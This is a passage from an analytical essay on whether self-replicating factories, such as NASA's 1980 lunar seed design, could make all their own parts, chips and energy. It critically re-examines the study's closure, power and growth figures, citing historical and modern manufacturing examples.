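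Treating m as constant is a simplification, because in a real factory it should fall as the list grows and machines already on the list can make many of the later parts. Once the factory has a gear-cutting machine for its first gear, a second gear may need only a different setting. m is also an average over parts that differ greatly. A bolt adds nothing to the list if the factory has a lathe, but a microchip needs a long chain of special equipment. If 999 of the 1,000 original kinds add nothing and the last one adds 1,000 new kinds, m is 1 for that round. Redesigning the factory to do without that one part would reduce m to zero.

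The computer scientist Szabo warns in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that trying to close the last 1% might open more loops than it closes. In the criterion, m could be well below 1 for most of a factory's parts but above 1 for the few that remain.

### Why the list must be finite

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro gave a general reason to expect the list to end. Their argument has three steps:

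1. If someone took apart all the machines in existence, the result would be a finite number of parts. Many would be identical, and many would belong to common types such as shafts, motors and wiring. Machines differ only in which parts they use, in the parts' dimensions and in how the parts fit together.
2. It takes a finite number of operations to make a finite number of parts. There are fewer operations than parts, since some machines can make more than one kind.
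3. The number of machines that carry out these operations is therefore finite too, and smaller still.

They applied the same reasoning to materials. A single process often yields several, such as silicon and oxygen, and a factory needs only a limited range of feedstock, such as bars, rods and plates.

The argument works because the machines that make parts are also machines, so the starting collection already includes their parts. The list of kinds must therefore stop growing, at worst once it includes every kind of part in existence.

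But this shows only that the list is finite. The pile in the first step contains every machine on Earth, and nothing in the other two steps makes it small enough for a factory that anyone could afford or land on the Moon. The claim that there are fewer machines than parts is realistic but can be misleading. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the NASA report's appendix on how the lunar factory would make its parts, describes a computer-controlled line at the Ingersoll-Rand Company that could make about 500 different parts with six machine tools. The line also had about 500 cutting tools for those machines. A self-replicating factory would have to make the cutting tools too, and replace them as they wore out.

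Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro recommended using a limited set of standard parts and as few operations as practical. This could shrink a factory, but Freitas and Gilbreath state that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown. Szabo also sees no good theory of the minimum complexity, and considers the network of real industrial operations too complex to model in enough detail. The forum post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* puts the minimum at the entire economy, which the finite-parts argument already gives as an upper limit.

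### Finding and filling the gaps

Without a theory of the minimum, a designer has to find the list of parts by working through an actual design. The NASA team called this closure engineering. The designer compares everything the factory needs with everything it can produce, and adds a machine wherever there is a gap. Each new machine needs its own parts, materials and power, which may open more gaps, so the designer makes the comparison again. Once no gaps remain, the designer repeats the process to remove "overclosure", or capacity the factory does not need.

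Suppose a factory can make everything in its machines except the gears. The designer adds a gear-cutting machine, but making its hardened steel cutter requires a furnace for hardening and a grinder for sharpening. The grinder needs an abrasive wheel, which has to be fired in a kiln. If the new furnace can also serve as the kiln, this chain of additions ends there. Later, the designer may notice that an ordinary milling machine, which the factory already has, can cut gears one tooth at a time. The designer can then remove the gear-cutting machine if the slower method still produces enough gears.

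Each pass through the design checks for qualitative closure (the factory makes every kind of part), quantitative closure (it makes enough of each) and throughput closure (it makes them fast enough). The team applied these three tests to eleven functions, giving 33 questions per pass: assembling machines, assembling subassemblies, machining parts, extracting materials, mining, transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and energy supply. If parts are missing or too few, the designer can add machines. If the factory is too slow, the designer can also change the machines or accept a longer replication time.

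Freitas and Merkle compare achieving parts closure to composing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains. Changing "nine" to "ten" changes the number of n's, i's and t's, so the writer has to correct those counts, and each correction changes the counts of other letters.

The team thought its procedure would work in theory but was cumbersome, and called for a more streamlined one. Depending on m, the procedure might never end. According to Freitas and Merkle, the few later attempts at closure analysis have focused mostly on whether a system could produce each of its materials, and less on quantities or anything other than materials.

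### A casting robot and a laser

The team did not complete the procedure for its own lunar factory. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, a rigorous demonstration would start with a complete inventory of the seed's parts, by type, size and number, and then show that the factory could make all of them from feedstock within a year. The team estimated that this would probably take tens of thousands of hours of work even for the simplest system, and it never compiled the inventory.

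Instead, it relied on a general list of the parts found in machines on Earth, such as bolts, pulleys, clutches, shafts, springs, gaskets and pipes. If the factory could make every class of part on this list, closure would at least be plausible. About 300 distinct fabrication techniques are in wide use, and the team thought that four would probably be enough for the seed:

- **Plaster casting.** A robot forms a mould from a pattern, or carves the shape directly into the setting plaster, and the factory fills the mould with molten aluminium. Moulds of heat-resistant cement serve for iron, and iron moulds serve for basalt.
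- **Laser machining.** A laser cuts, welds or smooths perhaps 10% of all parts after casting.
- **Vapour deposition.** Aluminium vapour condenses on a mould to form thin sheet for mirrors and solar cells. The laser can also slice the sheet into wire.
- **Extrusion.** The factory draws molten basalt into fibres, which insulate the wire.

To keep the number of processes down, the team wanted simple, sturdy parts with no finer finish than their job required.

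The study then checked whether one casting robot could make all the parts for a 100-ton seed in a year. It assumed that a typical part has a mass of 0.1 kg, which means the seed contains about a million parts. A robot that casts 100 parts at a time would have to complete 10,000 rounds a year, or one every 52 minutes, which leaves about half a minute to shape each mould. The study judged this feasible because most parts would be simple or have a pattern in stock.

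This calculation covers the number of parts but not their variety. To estimate variety, the team assumed that the seed would contain an average of 1,000 copies of each part, which gives 1,000 different kinds. A library with one pattern of each kind would then have a mass of 100 kg. If the average were only 100 copies, there would be 10,000 kinds and the library would have a mass of a ton. The closure procedure is supposed to find the number of kinds, but here the team assumed it.

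The laser is an example of what an inventory might have found. Its materials don't seem to be a problem, since a carbon dioxide laser would need only a few percent of the carbon, nitrogen and helium that the factory could extract. A common objection is that the laser's mirrors must be very accurate, but according to the appendix, a laser can finish a rough mirror accurately enough for use in another laser.

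But the laser also needs a window to let the beam out. Industry commonly makes these windows from zinc selenide, and the factory's 18 elements include neither zinc nor selenium. Rock salt also lets the beam through, and its sensitivity to moisture should matter less on the Moon. The factory would then need equipment to grow and polish salt crystals, though. The team acknowledged in the appendix that it could not satisfactorily settle parts and assembly closure for the laser. It included the laser as an illustration and did not commit to using one.

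The team estimated the mass of the fabrication sector from earlier studies of other facilities, including machine shops and a fibreglass plant, rather than from these four processes. It took the output per kilogram of plant from those studies and scaled it to 100 tons a year, which is why the estimate covers such a wide range. The team thought the upper end more realistic. The appendix covers only "bulk" parts and leaves out electronics.

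### Ford's River Rouge plant

Freitas and Merkle cite a real example, the River Rouge complex, which the Ford Motor Company began building near Detroit in 1917. They credit it with nearly 100% closure in making and assembling car parts. Iron ore, coal and limestone arrived from Ford's own mines and quarries, and the plant made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines.

This overstates the plant's independence. The Henry Ford museum's *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025) reports that Ford aimed for total self-sufficiency but never fully achieved it. The Rouge never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers. Freitas and Merkle also write that its rubber came straight from Ford's plantations in Brazil. According to The Henry Ford's *Ford Rubber Plantations in Brazil* (2025), commercial tapping began only in 1942 and yielded 750 tons of latex that year, about 2% of the 38,000 tons Ford needed annually.

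The number of suppliers does not show how much of each car they provided. The museum also says that the Rouge eventually produced almost every component of the Model T, so closure for cars may well have been high by mass.

To pass the NASA team's test, however, the plant would have had to make its own machinery as well as cars. According to Assembly Magazine's *Automation Pioneers*, Ford's toolmakers had built more than 140 specialised machine tools by 1915, along with several thousand dies, jigs and fixtures. But the company had installed 15,000 specialised machine tools by 1914, so its own made up only about 1%. It developed others with outside builders, including a 1912 Ingersoll milling machine that could mill 15 engine blocks in one batch (The Henry Ford, 2020).

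Those machines stood in Ford's earlier Highland Park plant, but the company still relied on outside builders after moving production to the Rouge. It bought 4,500 new machine tools for the change to the Model A in 1927. In 1926 Henry Ford wrote that about 90% of the company's equipment was standard and that his engineers adapted it to particular tasks. The Rouge got a new tool-and-die building in 1938, where staff designed, built and repaired specialised tools and machines for the whole plant, according to The Henry Ford's *Men Working in the Tool & Die Shop, Ford Rouge Plant, 1940*. The Rouge therefore seems to have made much of its tooling and some special machines, but bought most of the 53,000 machine tools that Assembly Magazine reports were there.

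Ford's plant could perhaps have made more of its own machines. Henry Ford remarked that even highly specialised machines are combinations of standard gears, keys, shafts and levers, which is close to von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's first step. A plant that could cast and machine engines could presumably have done the same for lathes. The company had little reason to try, since it could buy them from specialist companies.

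In the late 1930s, the Rouge's pressed-steel building made more than 2,000 different parts, using more than 4,000 presses and 10,000 workers, according to The Henry Ford's *Tool and Die Department in Pressed Steel Building*. That is twice as many kinds of part as the NASA team assumed for its entire lunar factory, and it counts parts for vehicles, not for the presses. The building needed so many presses and workers because the Rouge could turn out 4,000 vehicles a day. A smaller plant could make the same parts more slowly, since the variety of parts depends much less on volume.

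Making so much in-house also hurt Ford when car sales collapsed in the Great Depression, because it could not cut costs as easily as competitors that bought more from suppliers, according to Assembly Magazine's *Ford's Rouge Assembly Plant Turns 100*.

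## Microchips, bearings and other parts the studies chose to import

Microchips were the hardest parts for a factory to make for itself. The engineer George Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, put them at "the top of everyone's list" of vitamin parts. The other usual entries are ball bearings and precision instruments, and a factory on the Moon would also struggle to make lubricants. All of these are light, so a factory could import them all and still have a closure above 90% by mass, but it would stop working without them. Freitas and Merkle compare the imports to vitamin C, which humans have to get from food although most other vertebrates make their own.

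### Where the 90–96% figure comes from

Freitas and Zachary reported that preliminary studies had found 90–96% closure attainable in space manufacturing, which left 4–10% to come from Earth as vitamin parts. They cited three works:

- a 1979 report by Edward Bock for the aerospace company General Dynamics, on manufacturing in space from lunar materials
- a 1979 study for NASA by Miller and Smith at MIT, on making large space systems from extraterrestrial materials
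- a 1980 article by O'Neill, Driggers and O'Leary on new routes to manufacturing in space

Freitas and Zachary added that the figure applied to "specific nonreplicating manufacturing applications". A plant that builds solar power stations in orbit makes girders, mirrors and huge areas of solar cells, which are mostly aluminium, silicon and glass. Its closure presumably describes how much of the power station can come from lunar material. The plant's own furnaces, robots and computers arrive from Earth and don't lower its closure.

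A self-replicating factory has to make its own furnaces, robots and computers too, and a ton of these machines contains many more motors, bearings and chips than a ton of solar array. Suppose a plant with 100 tons of machinery makes 1,000 tons of arrays a year, 960 of them from local material. It is 96% closed for arrays. If it can make only the frames, housings and cables of its own machines, which weigh 70 tons, it is 70% closed for copying itself.

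The O'Neill article considered growth, and the NASA team used its estimates for partly self-replicating lunar factories when choosing the mass of the seed. But Freitas and Zachary did not apply the 90–96% figure to those factories. They based their own advice to settle for 90–95% closure in a self-replicating factory on the extraction ratios. That advice concerns chemical elements, so a factory could follow it without being able to make bearings.

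Small differences in closure make a large difference to imports. Friedman calculated that 96% closure in lunar solar cells would cut the material shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. At 90% closure the factor would be 10, so the plant would need two and a half times as much imported material. Imports also limit how fast a factory can grow, as a later section explains.

### Why light parts are hard to make

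The decision to import was partly economic. Freitas and Gilbreath expected the Space Shuttle to carry cargo to low Earth orbit for about $1,000 per kilogram, when most goods on Earth were worth $1–2 per kilogram. Launching a steel beam would therefore multiply its cost several hundred times, while launching a chip worth more than $1,000 per kilogram would less than double the chip's cost. This was a reason to make beams on site and import chips.

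The technical reason for importing these parts is that precise manufacturing takes a lot of equipment for each kilogram of output. The orbiting factory chapter in Freitas and Gilbreath's volume describes a proposed machine that sprays metal powder into a die, where the grains weld together on impact. Each kilogram of machinery might produce 1 to 10 kg of parts an hour if they can be porous. Parts with very close tolerances need a mixture of grain sizes and more careful placement of the smallest grains, which lowers the rate to 0.01 kg an hour or less. At that rate, the machine would need at least 100 hours to produce its own mass in parts.

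The lunar factory would have had a similar problem with ball bearings. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 mm on small parts, with a surface finish of 2–3 micrometres at best. The balls in an ordinary industrial bearing are round to within about a micrometre. A cast ball would need grinding and polishing to reduce its errors about a hundredfold, and the grinding machine's spindle also runs on precise bearings.

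Bearings also need lubricants, especially in a vacuum, where bare metal surfaces can weld together on contact. Freitas and Gilbreath list twelve kinds of component that manufacturing in space requires and single out lubricants and laser gases as a major problem because these contain elements that are rare on the Moon. Ellery suggests talc, a dry lubricant that works in a high vacuum, where silicone oil tends to evaporate. A factory could make talc by heating a common magnesium silicate with silica and water to 200–500 °C.

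Designers can avoid some ball bearings by letting the shaft turn in a plain sleeve, which is much easier to make but causes more friction and wear.

A workshop can make a flatter reference surface than any it started with, without a flatter one to check it against. Nineteenth-century toolmakers did this by working three metal plates against each other in pairs. Two plates can match while one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but three plates can all match each other only if they are flat. The method takes time, skill and a way to compare the plates, so precision instruments are slow to produce but not impossible. Chips are harder because they need extreme purity as well as precision, over hundreds of consecutive steps.

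### The mass of the equipment behind a chip

Friedman thought closure studies paid too little attention to the mass of equipment relative to its output. It takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips, so he considered chips a poor choice for a self-replicating factory to make for itself, "at least early in the evolution". Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1 for a chip-making machine that weighs several tons and contains several ounces of chips.

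This number only restates the phrase "tons to ounces" as a ratio, since a metric ton is about 35,000 ounces. It isn't based on any particular machine.

Freitas and Merkle also estimate that the machine would take 24 days to make its own mass in chips if it finished one chip a minute. That is about 35,000 minutes, so each chip would have to weigh several ounces. A bare chip of one square centimetre weighs about 0.2 g. At one such chip a minute, a three-ton machine would need 15 million minutes, or more than 28 years, to make its own mass.

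But neither figure measures what replication requires. The machine's copy needs only a few ounces of chips, or several hundred, which is less than a day's work. The difficulty is that the factory has to include the chip-making equipment and copy that too.

Comparing cargo masses shows when making chips locally becomes worthwhile. Suppose each new 100-ton factory needs 10 kg of bare chips, and a complete chip plant has a mass of 7 tons. The plant then has the same mass as the chips for 700 factories. If the number of factories doubles every year, it reaches 700 in a little under ten years. Importing is better at first, and making chips is better later, as Friedman's qualification implies. But if the plant's mass is 7,000 tons, it takes another ten doublings to justify the cargo, and no 100-ton factory could copy the plant in a year.

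The relevant figure is therefore the mass of the whole plant, because a ratio for one machine leaves most of it out. The machine needs wafers, masks that carry the circuit patterns, pure gases and a clean room, as well as other machines to deposit, etch and test the layers. A closed factory would also need the plants that purify the silicon and the companies that build the machines.

### Electronics in the 1980 study

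The 1980 study covered electronics in two parts of its report and completed the analysis in neither. The chapter on an orbiting factory in Freitas and Gilbreath's volume describes "starting kits" of machines that would make most of the mass of the next generation. It lists electronics as a medium-term product, after simple structures and before robots. A table lists control circuits, electric heaters, optical glass and laser gas as products that only second- or later-generation equipment could make. The chapter's text names only the glass and the laser gas as exceptions, so a reader could easily conclude that the first kits could make the circuits.

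For the lunar factory, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives only a rough estimate, based on a personal communication, that the chip-making equipment would have a mass of 7,000 kg and use perhaps 20 kW. That mass is more than twice the 3,000 kg that the team bracketed in its own mass estimates. At both ends of the team's range, the subsystem masses already account for nearly all of the total, which leaves no room for a 7,000 kg plant. The seed that the team called tentatively feasible therefore seems to have had no chip plant in its mass budget.

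Both the appendix and Freitas and Zachary's paper refer to a companion paper by William Zachary for the details. His feasibility study, presented at the same conference in 1981, covered making integrated circuits and other electronic components in space from lunar materials. The team cited it for the claim that chip-making in space may not need "wet chemistry", meaning baths of acid, solvent and very pure water. Plasmas and beams can do some of this work in a vacuum, and factories on Earth were beginning to adopt such dry methods in the 1980s. The team still kept the wet reagents in its list of chemicals.

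Dry processing would help with materials closure, since the factory has little hydrogen for water. It would help much less with parts closure, because the factory would still have to build a plasma etcher, an ion source and a machine to draw the circuit patterns.

The number of chips could also have been a problem. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the seed needed about 16 billion bits to operate. Memory chips around 1980 held at most 64 kilobits, so the seed would have needed about 240,000 of them. To equip one copy a year, the plant would have had to finish a working memory chip about every two minutes, not counting processors. A single modern memory chip can hold 16 billion bits, but making one requires a far more complicated plant.

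### Chip production today

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Inside each one, a laser hits some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into plasma, which emits the light. Air, glass and almost every other material absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

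One EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and a mass of around 180 tons, more than the NASA team's entire seed. Its light source uses a carbon dioxide laser, a type for which the team could not establish parts closure. ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers across all its products. A leading-edge chip plant, or fab, uses many other machines as well. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, expects its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people, and many of their skills are not fully written down.

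The NASA team's factory could extract silicon from soil, but chips require silicon that is at least 99.9999999% pure. To reach that purity, producers turn crude silicon into a gas, distil it and deposit it as polycrystalline silicon. TSI's *CHIPS in Space* (2026), a white paper from the Texas A&M University System, reports that over 95% of the crystals used in chip-making start from this material. It also reports that East Asia produces more than 80% of the world's silicon, with China far ahead of other suppliers. The United States has minimal capacity for making the crystals, so even an economy of that size currently imports some of the material for its chips.

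Work on making electronics in space is still at an early stage. NASA has been developing printers that lay down circuits in conductive ink, and planned to bring them to technology readiness levels 3–4, roughly from proof of concept to a laboratory test. One of the project's tasks is to place chips in the printed circuits, which suggests that the chips would still come from Earth. In March 2025, NASA selected Astral Materials to test a furnace for growing silicon crystals, which are only the starting material for chips, on aircraft flights that briefly simulate weightlessness (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA taps Astral Materials to conduct parabolic flight tests*, 2025).

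### Older and coarser chips

A factory could avoid EUV lithography by making simpler chips. These might be enough for motor controllers, which need very little computing power, but the AI systems that would run a self-sufficient industry need a lot.

A language model with a trillion weights, the size of some openly released models, can serve as a rough test. At one byte per weight, it needs a terabyte of memory. If it uses 50 billion weights for each token (a fragment of text) it produces, it performs about 100 billion arithmetic operations per token.

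Google's first AI processor, which entered service in 2015, could do 92 trillion simple operations a second. Manufacturers can make its 28-nanometre circuits without EUV lithography. Each processor came with 8 gigabytes of memory, so 125 of them could hold the model. Reading 50 billion weights spread evenly across the 125 would take about 12 milliseconds. Passing data between the processors would increase this time, perhaps by a large factor, but the model would probably still run at a useful speed.

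Older chips could therefore run present AI models, but would need more silicon and electricity to do it. Training a new model takes much more computation. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of recent large ones, would fully occupy about 35,000 processors of that speed for a year.

The factory could not use much older chips, because the model's weights alone would fill about 120 million of the 64-kilobit chips of 1980. A 28-nanometre plant still needs pure silicon, dozens of masks and lithography machines with very accurate lenses.

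### Drawing circuits with electron beams

An electron beam can draw a pattern directly onto a wafer, which removes the need for masks and most of the optics. The equipment has to work in a vacuum, and the Moon provides one. Chipmakers use electron beams to make the masks for other machines, but rarely to make chips in quantity, because a beam draws each pattern bit by bit instead of printing it all at once.

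The time per layer is the electric charge needed per unit area, multiplied by the area and divided by the beam current:

t = D × A / I

One square centimetre takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, with a charge of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 10 nanoamperes. A chip with 40 patterned layers takes about 4.6 days per square centimetre.

This speed is far too slow for mass production, but a self-replicating factory could build many slow machines. Suppose the processors and memory for our model contain 1,500 square centimetres of silicon. Drawing the patterns would take one machine 19 years, so about 20 machines could finish in a year if no chip failed. In practice many would fail, and the machines would also need time to align each layer with the one below.

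Electron beams could in principle supply chips that run present models, though only for a few copies at a time. They replace only one stage of production, so the factory must still purify materials, deposit and etch layers, and test the chips. It must also make the beam machines, whose control electronics contain chips.

### Vacuum tubes

Ellery's *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) reviews how industry makes transistors, concludes that making them this way is not feasible on the Moon, and proposes vacuum tubes instead. In a vacuum tube, a heated cathode releases electrons and a voltage controls their flow. Ellery's lunar chemistry could supply tungsten for the cathode from nickel-iron meteorites, calcium oxide to coat it from anorthite, and glass from silica.

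A conventional processor built from tubes would be very large, so the proposal replaces it with recurrent neural networks, circuits whose outputs feed back into their inputs. A magnetic memory holds the instructions, and a 3D printer reads them and prints the neural circuits the machine needs. The memory plays much the same role as the tape in von Neumann's replicator.

This may be enough to control motors and simple robots. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery argues that printing motors and their control electronics would show that a suitable 3D printer could be a universal constructor, and concludes that self-replicating machines are "within reach". Ellery describes the paper's experiments as preliminary.

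Vacuum tubes could not realistically run a present language model. ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and did 5,000 additions a second. At that rate, the 100 billion operations for one token would take more than seven months. Printed neural circuits avoid this delay because all their parts work at the same time, but they need a physical component for every weight. A trillion components of one milligram each would weigh 1,000 tons, ten times as much as the NASA seed, not counting tubes, wires or power supplies. An industry that relied on tubes would need far simpler control or have to get its intelligence from elsewhere.

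### Molecular manufacturing

Freitas and Merkle accept Friedman's conclusion for large machines but reject it for microscopic ones. Their example is a robot arm designed by Eric Drexler, an early advocate of building things molecule by molecule. The arm would contain about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts averaging about 82,000 atoms each, so it would have only about 50 times the mass of a part it makes, compared with 35,000 times for the chip machine. At a million atoms a second, it would place as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds. The chip machine takes 24 days, a difference Freitas and Merkle call a six-order-of-magnitude improvement.

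The comparison favors the arm because it leaves out whatever supplies the arm with suitable molecules, power and instructions, much as the figure for the chip machine leaves out the fab. The arm's speed is also a design goal, and nobody has built such an arm.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so producing it in a year at this speed would take some 1.6 trillion arms. Together the arms would have a mass of only a little more than a tenth of a milligram, but each would need a steady supply of molecules and correct instructions.

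If the method worked as its advocates hope, it would control the position of each atom, so it could probably build computers powerful enough for present AI models. It would also make chips, bearings and instruments by the same process as everything else, which would largely remove the distinction between bulk parts and vitamin parts. For now, nobody knows how to build the industry that would replace existing chip manufacturing.

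## Energy closure and the speed of replication

A factory that can make all its own parts still needs power, and its power plant is one of the machines it has to copy. Energy closure therefore depends partly on how long the plant takes to produce the energy needed to build another. If that takes twenty years, the factory can't copy itself any faster.

### The energy condition

Over one replication time, the power plant must yield enough energy to run the factory and to build its copy, including a second power plant. This can be written as

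W × T ≥ r × W × T + E_plant + E_rest

Here W is the plant's average output and T is the replication time. The fraction r is the share of the output that goes to anything other than copying, such as repairs, computing or goods for export. E_plant is the energy it takes to make the new power plant, and E_rest is the energy for the rest of the new factory. Solving for T gives a lower limit:

T ≥ (E_plant + E_rest) / (W × (1 − r))

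E_plant / W is the power plant's energy payback time. Suppose this is one year, the rest of the factory takes twice as much energy to build as the power plant, and 40% of the plant's output goes to uses other than replication. The factory then needs at least (1 + 2) / 0.6 = 5 years to copy itself.

Freitas and Gilbreath also apply the NASA team's three closure tests to energy, treating the amount of energy separately from the speed of supply. A small plant that runs for decades may produce enough energy to build a copy, but too slowly to finish it on schedule.

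The energy also has to be in a form that each machine can use. The lunar factory melts basalt and metals in solar furnaces of 30 kW each. Ellery estimates that lenses can turn about 90% of sunlight into heat at around 1,500 °C, so about 25 square metres of lens could run one furnace. Solar cells would need about 200 square metres to do the same, but lenses can't power motors or computers.

### The lunar seed's power budget

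The team estimated that a 100-ton seed would need 0.47 to 11.5 MW to make 100 tons of its own components in a working year. The table combines some of its entries.

| Subsystem | Low estimate (kW) | High estimate (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 380 | 11,000 |
| Fabrication, without electronics | 0.3 | 345 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 56 | 76 |
| Central computer | 37 | 37 |
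| Paving and mining robots | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 473 | 11,478 |

Chemical processing accounts for 80% of the low estimate of power demand and 96% of the high one, so most of the uncertainty in the total comes from chemical processing. The team used a nominal figure of 1.7 MW, near the bottom of the range.

The solar canopy was designed to supply this nominal figure. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, the NASA report's appendix on the power plant, assumes that good solar cells yield about 150 watts per square metre with the Sun at 45°, so a disc with a radius of 60 metres yields 1.7 MW. The panels have a mass of 13.6 tons at 8 kg per kilowatt, a figure the appendix takes from design studies of solar arrays in space. The appendix allows 22 tons for the whole canopy, including cables and transformers.

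At 11.5 MW, the disc would need a radius of 156 metres, and the panels alone would have a mass of 92 tons. But the team's mass estimates include the same 22-ton canopy at both ends of the range, so the upper total of 146 tons leaves out most of the power plant that the upper power estimate requires.

Running at 1.7 MW for a year takes about 54 million megajoules (MJ), or 540 MJ for each kilogram of new factory. The full range is about 150 to 3,600 MJ per kilogram. Smelting aluminium takes about 14 kWh of electricity per kilogram, or 50 MJ, according to International Aluminium Institute figures. Crude silicon takes slightly less, and refining it for solar cells adds very roughly 200 MJ. The nominal 540 MJ is therefore well above what metals need and enough for pure silicon, but the low estimate of 150 MJ would not cover the silicon.

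A smelter on Earth starts with refined alumina, whereas the lunar factory starts with 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product. Its 540 MJ per kilogram of product averages 12 MJ per kilogram of soil, and melting rock takes less than 2 MJ per kilogram. At the extraction ratio of 1,631 that the team calculated for demandite, the average would be only 0.33 MJ, enough to heat the soil by a few hundred degrees, so the short list of elements saves energy as well as digging.

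### Power through the lunar night

The canopy produces no power during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply* lists ways to keep the factory running, including batteries, flywheels, compressed gas, nuclear plants and power beamed from orbit, but does not explore them in depth. Without one of them, the factory goes on standby every night, so the seed's one-year replication takes two calendar years.

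Running the factory at 1.7 MW through one lunar night takes about 600 MWh. Lithium-ion batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram would need a mass of 3,000 tons to hold that much energy, thirty times the mass of the seed, and the canopy would have to double in size to charge them. Letting the factory stand idle at night and building a second one would clearly take less material.

The study's other design, in which complete factories copy themselves, needs far more power, which *Feasibility* puts in the gigawatt range. At the seed's ratio of power to mass, one gigawatt would run a factory of about 59,000 tons. The reference design assumes a solar power station that is 15% efficient, produces tens of gigawatts and covers tens of square kilometres. These figures only just agree, since even 10 GW requires about 50 square kilometres of panels facing the Sun. Each factory makes the solar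 equipment its replicas will need as well as its regular products, so the design accounts for the energy condition.

At night, this factory could burn aluminium, magnesium or calcium that it had produced with spare power during the day. Aluminium releases about 31 MJ per kilogram when it burns, and a generator might turn a third of this into electricity. Smelting each kilogram takes about 50 MJ, so the factory would recover only about a fifth of that energy. To run at the same rate day and night, it would need about six times the solar capacity of a factory that ran only by day.

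A site near the lunar south pole could avoid most of the darkness. In slides published by the Lunar Surface Innovation Consortium (LSIC, 2024), a company claims that as few as three well-placed power stations there could provide almost continuous power. But the seed would need a new design there. The polar Sun stays near the horizon, so a flat roof would catch very little light, and the soil differs from the maria soil for which the team calculated its extraction ratio.

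### Ellery's case for fission

Unlike the NASA team, Ellery favours nuclear power. Fission runs day and night, and Ellery argues that a factory could build reactors from lunar resources. Outside work on self-replication, Lockheed Martin's plans for lunar infrastructure also include exploring fission as a source of power at night, according to SpaceNews' *Lockheed Martin unveils solar power array for Artemis program*.

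Ellery bases the reactor on the Magnox, an early British type that runs on natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant. Graphite slows the neutrons, carbon dioxide carries away the heat, and a magnesium alloy encases the fuel. The magnesium would come from the mineral olivine. For fuel, Ellery proposes mining thorium from the Moon's KREEP deposits. Thorium becomes fissile uranium-233 after absorbing neutrons. It averages 1–2 parts per million on the Moon and reaches about 7 in the richest large region.

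Each 20-tonne factory module would have 2 MW of electricity, the output of a solar array 100 metres square. That is about six times as much power per tonne as the NASA seed. A module that took a year to copy itself would use nearly 3,200 MJ per kilogram. It would have to finish in about two months to stay within the seed's 540 MJ per kilogram.

The reactor's size is the main difficulty. Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, built in 1942, needed roughly 40 tons of natural uranium and more than 300 tons of graphite to sustain a chain reaction, and it produced almost no power. Making 300 tons of graphite from the carbon in maria soil would take about 3 million tons of soil. Ellery also considers carbon-rich meteorites as a source. Uranium-233 would allow a smaller core once the factory had bred enough of it. Even so, a reactor of this type would make sense only as a shared plant for many modules.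 Imported enriched fuel would permit a smaller reactor, but the factory would no longer have energy closure.

### Throughput closure and wear

Energy sets one lower limit on the replication time, and every other stage of production sets its own. If the power plant can supply the energy for a copy in one year but the smelters need three years to make the metal, the factory takes three years to replicate and lacks throughput closure on any shorter schedule.

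Accepting a longer replication time T solves this problem only up to a point, because machines wear out in the meantime. If a machine lasts L years on average, replacements take up a share T / L of the factory's output. Only the rest enlarges the factory, so its stock of machinery grows at 1/T − 1/L per year. The table assumes that a tenth of the machinery wears out each year and that new machines start work immediately.

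| Replication time (years) | Output spent on replacements | Net growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 6.9 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.1% | 62 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | never |

A factory that takes nine years to copy itself, with machines that last ten, technically passes the test but takes decades to double. For a factory to grow at a useful rate, its machines must produce their own mass well before they wear out.

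The team's growth formulas do not account for wear. This is optimistic for the Moon, where dust is abrasive and factories would go through extreme temperature changes. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply* also acknowledges that the canopy design does not prevent the solar cells from degrading.

### The 1980 growth table

The study's best-known growth claim is that the factory's output could reach about a million tons a year in "just 10 years". The figure comes from a table with two modes of growth, of which these are a few rows:

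| Working years | Calendar years | Simple doubling (tons a year) | "Fast exponential" (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

In simple doubling, each unit builds its own replica in a year. With a year of setup, the time in years to reach N units is T = 1 + log₂ N, which gives 512 units after ten working years. At 100 tons per unit, they produce 51,200 tons a year. Reaching the million tons in ten working years, or twenty calendar years, requires the second mode, in which all units work together on one replica at a time.

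The printed formula for output, P = 100 log₂ N, is wrong. It gives only 900 tons a year for 512 units. The table uses P = 100 × N, as the description implies. Freitas and Zachary print the same wrong formula in their conference paper.

The formula for cooperative growth seems to contain an error too. With N units at work, the next one takes 1/N of a year, and the team gives the total time as

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

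If the first term is the year of setup, only one unit exists when it ends, and that unit needs a full year to build the second. The formula allows it half a year. Correcting this gives

T = 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

The factory then has about 4,550 units after ten working years, instead of 12,367, and produces 455,000 tons a year. Output reaches a million tons a year during the eleventh working year. The text also puts output after 18 years at more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time, but the table gives 3.7 billion.

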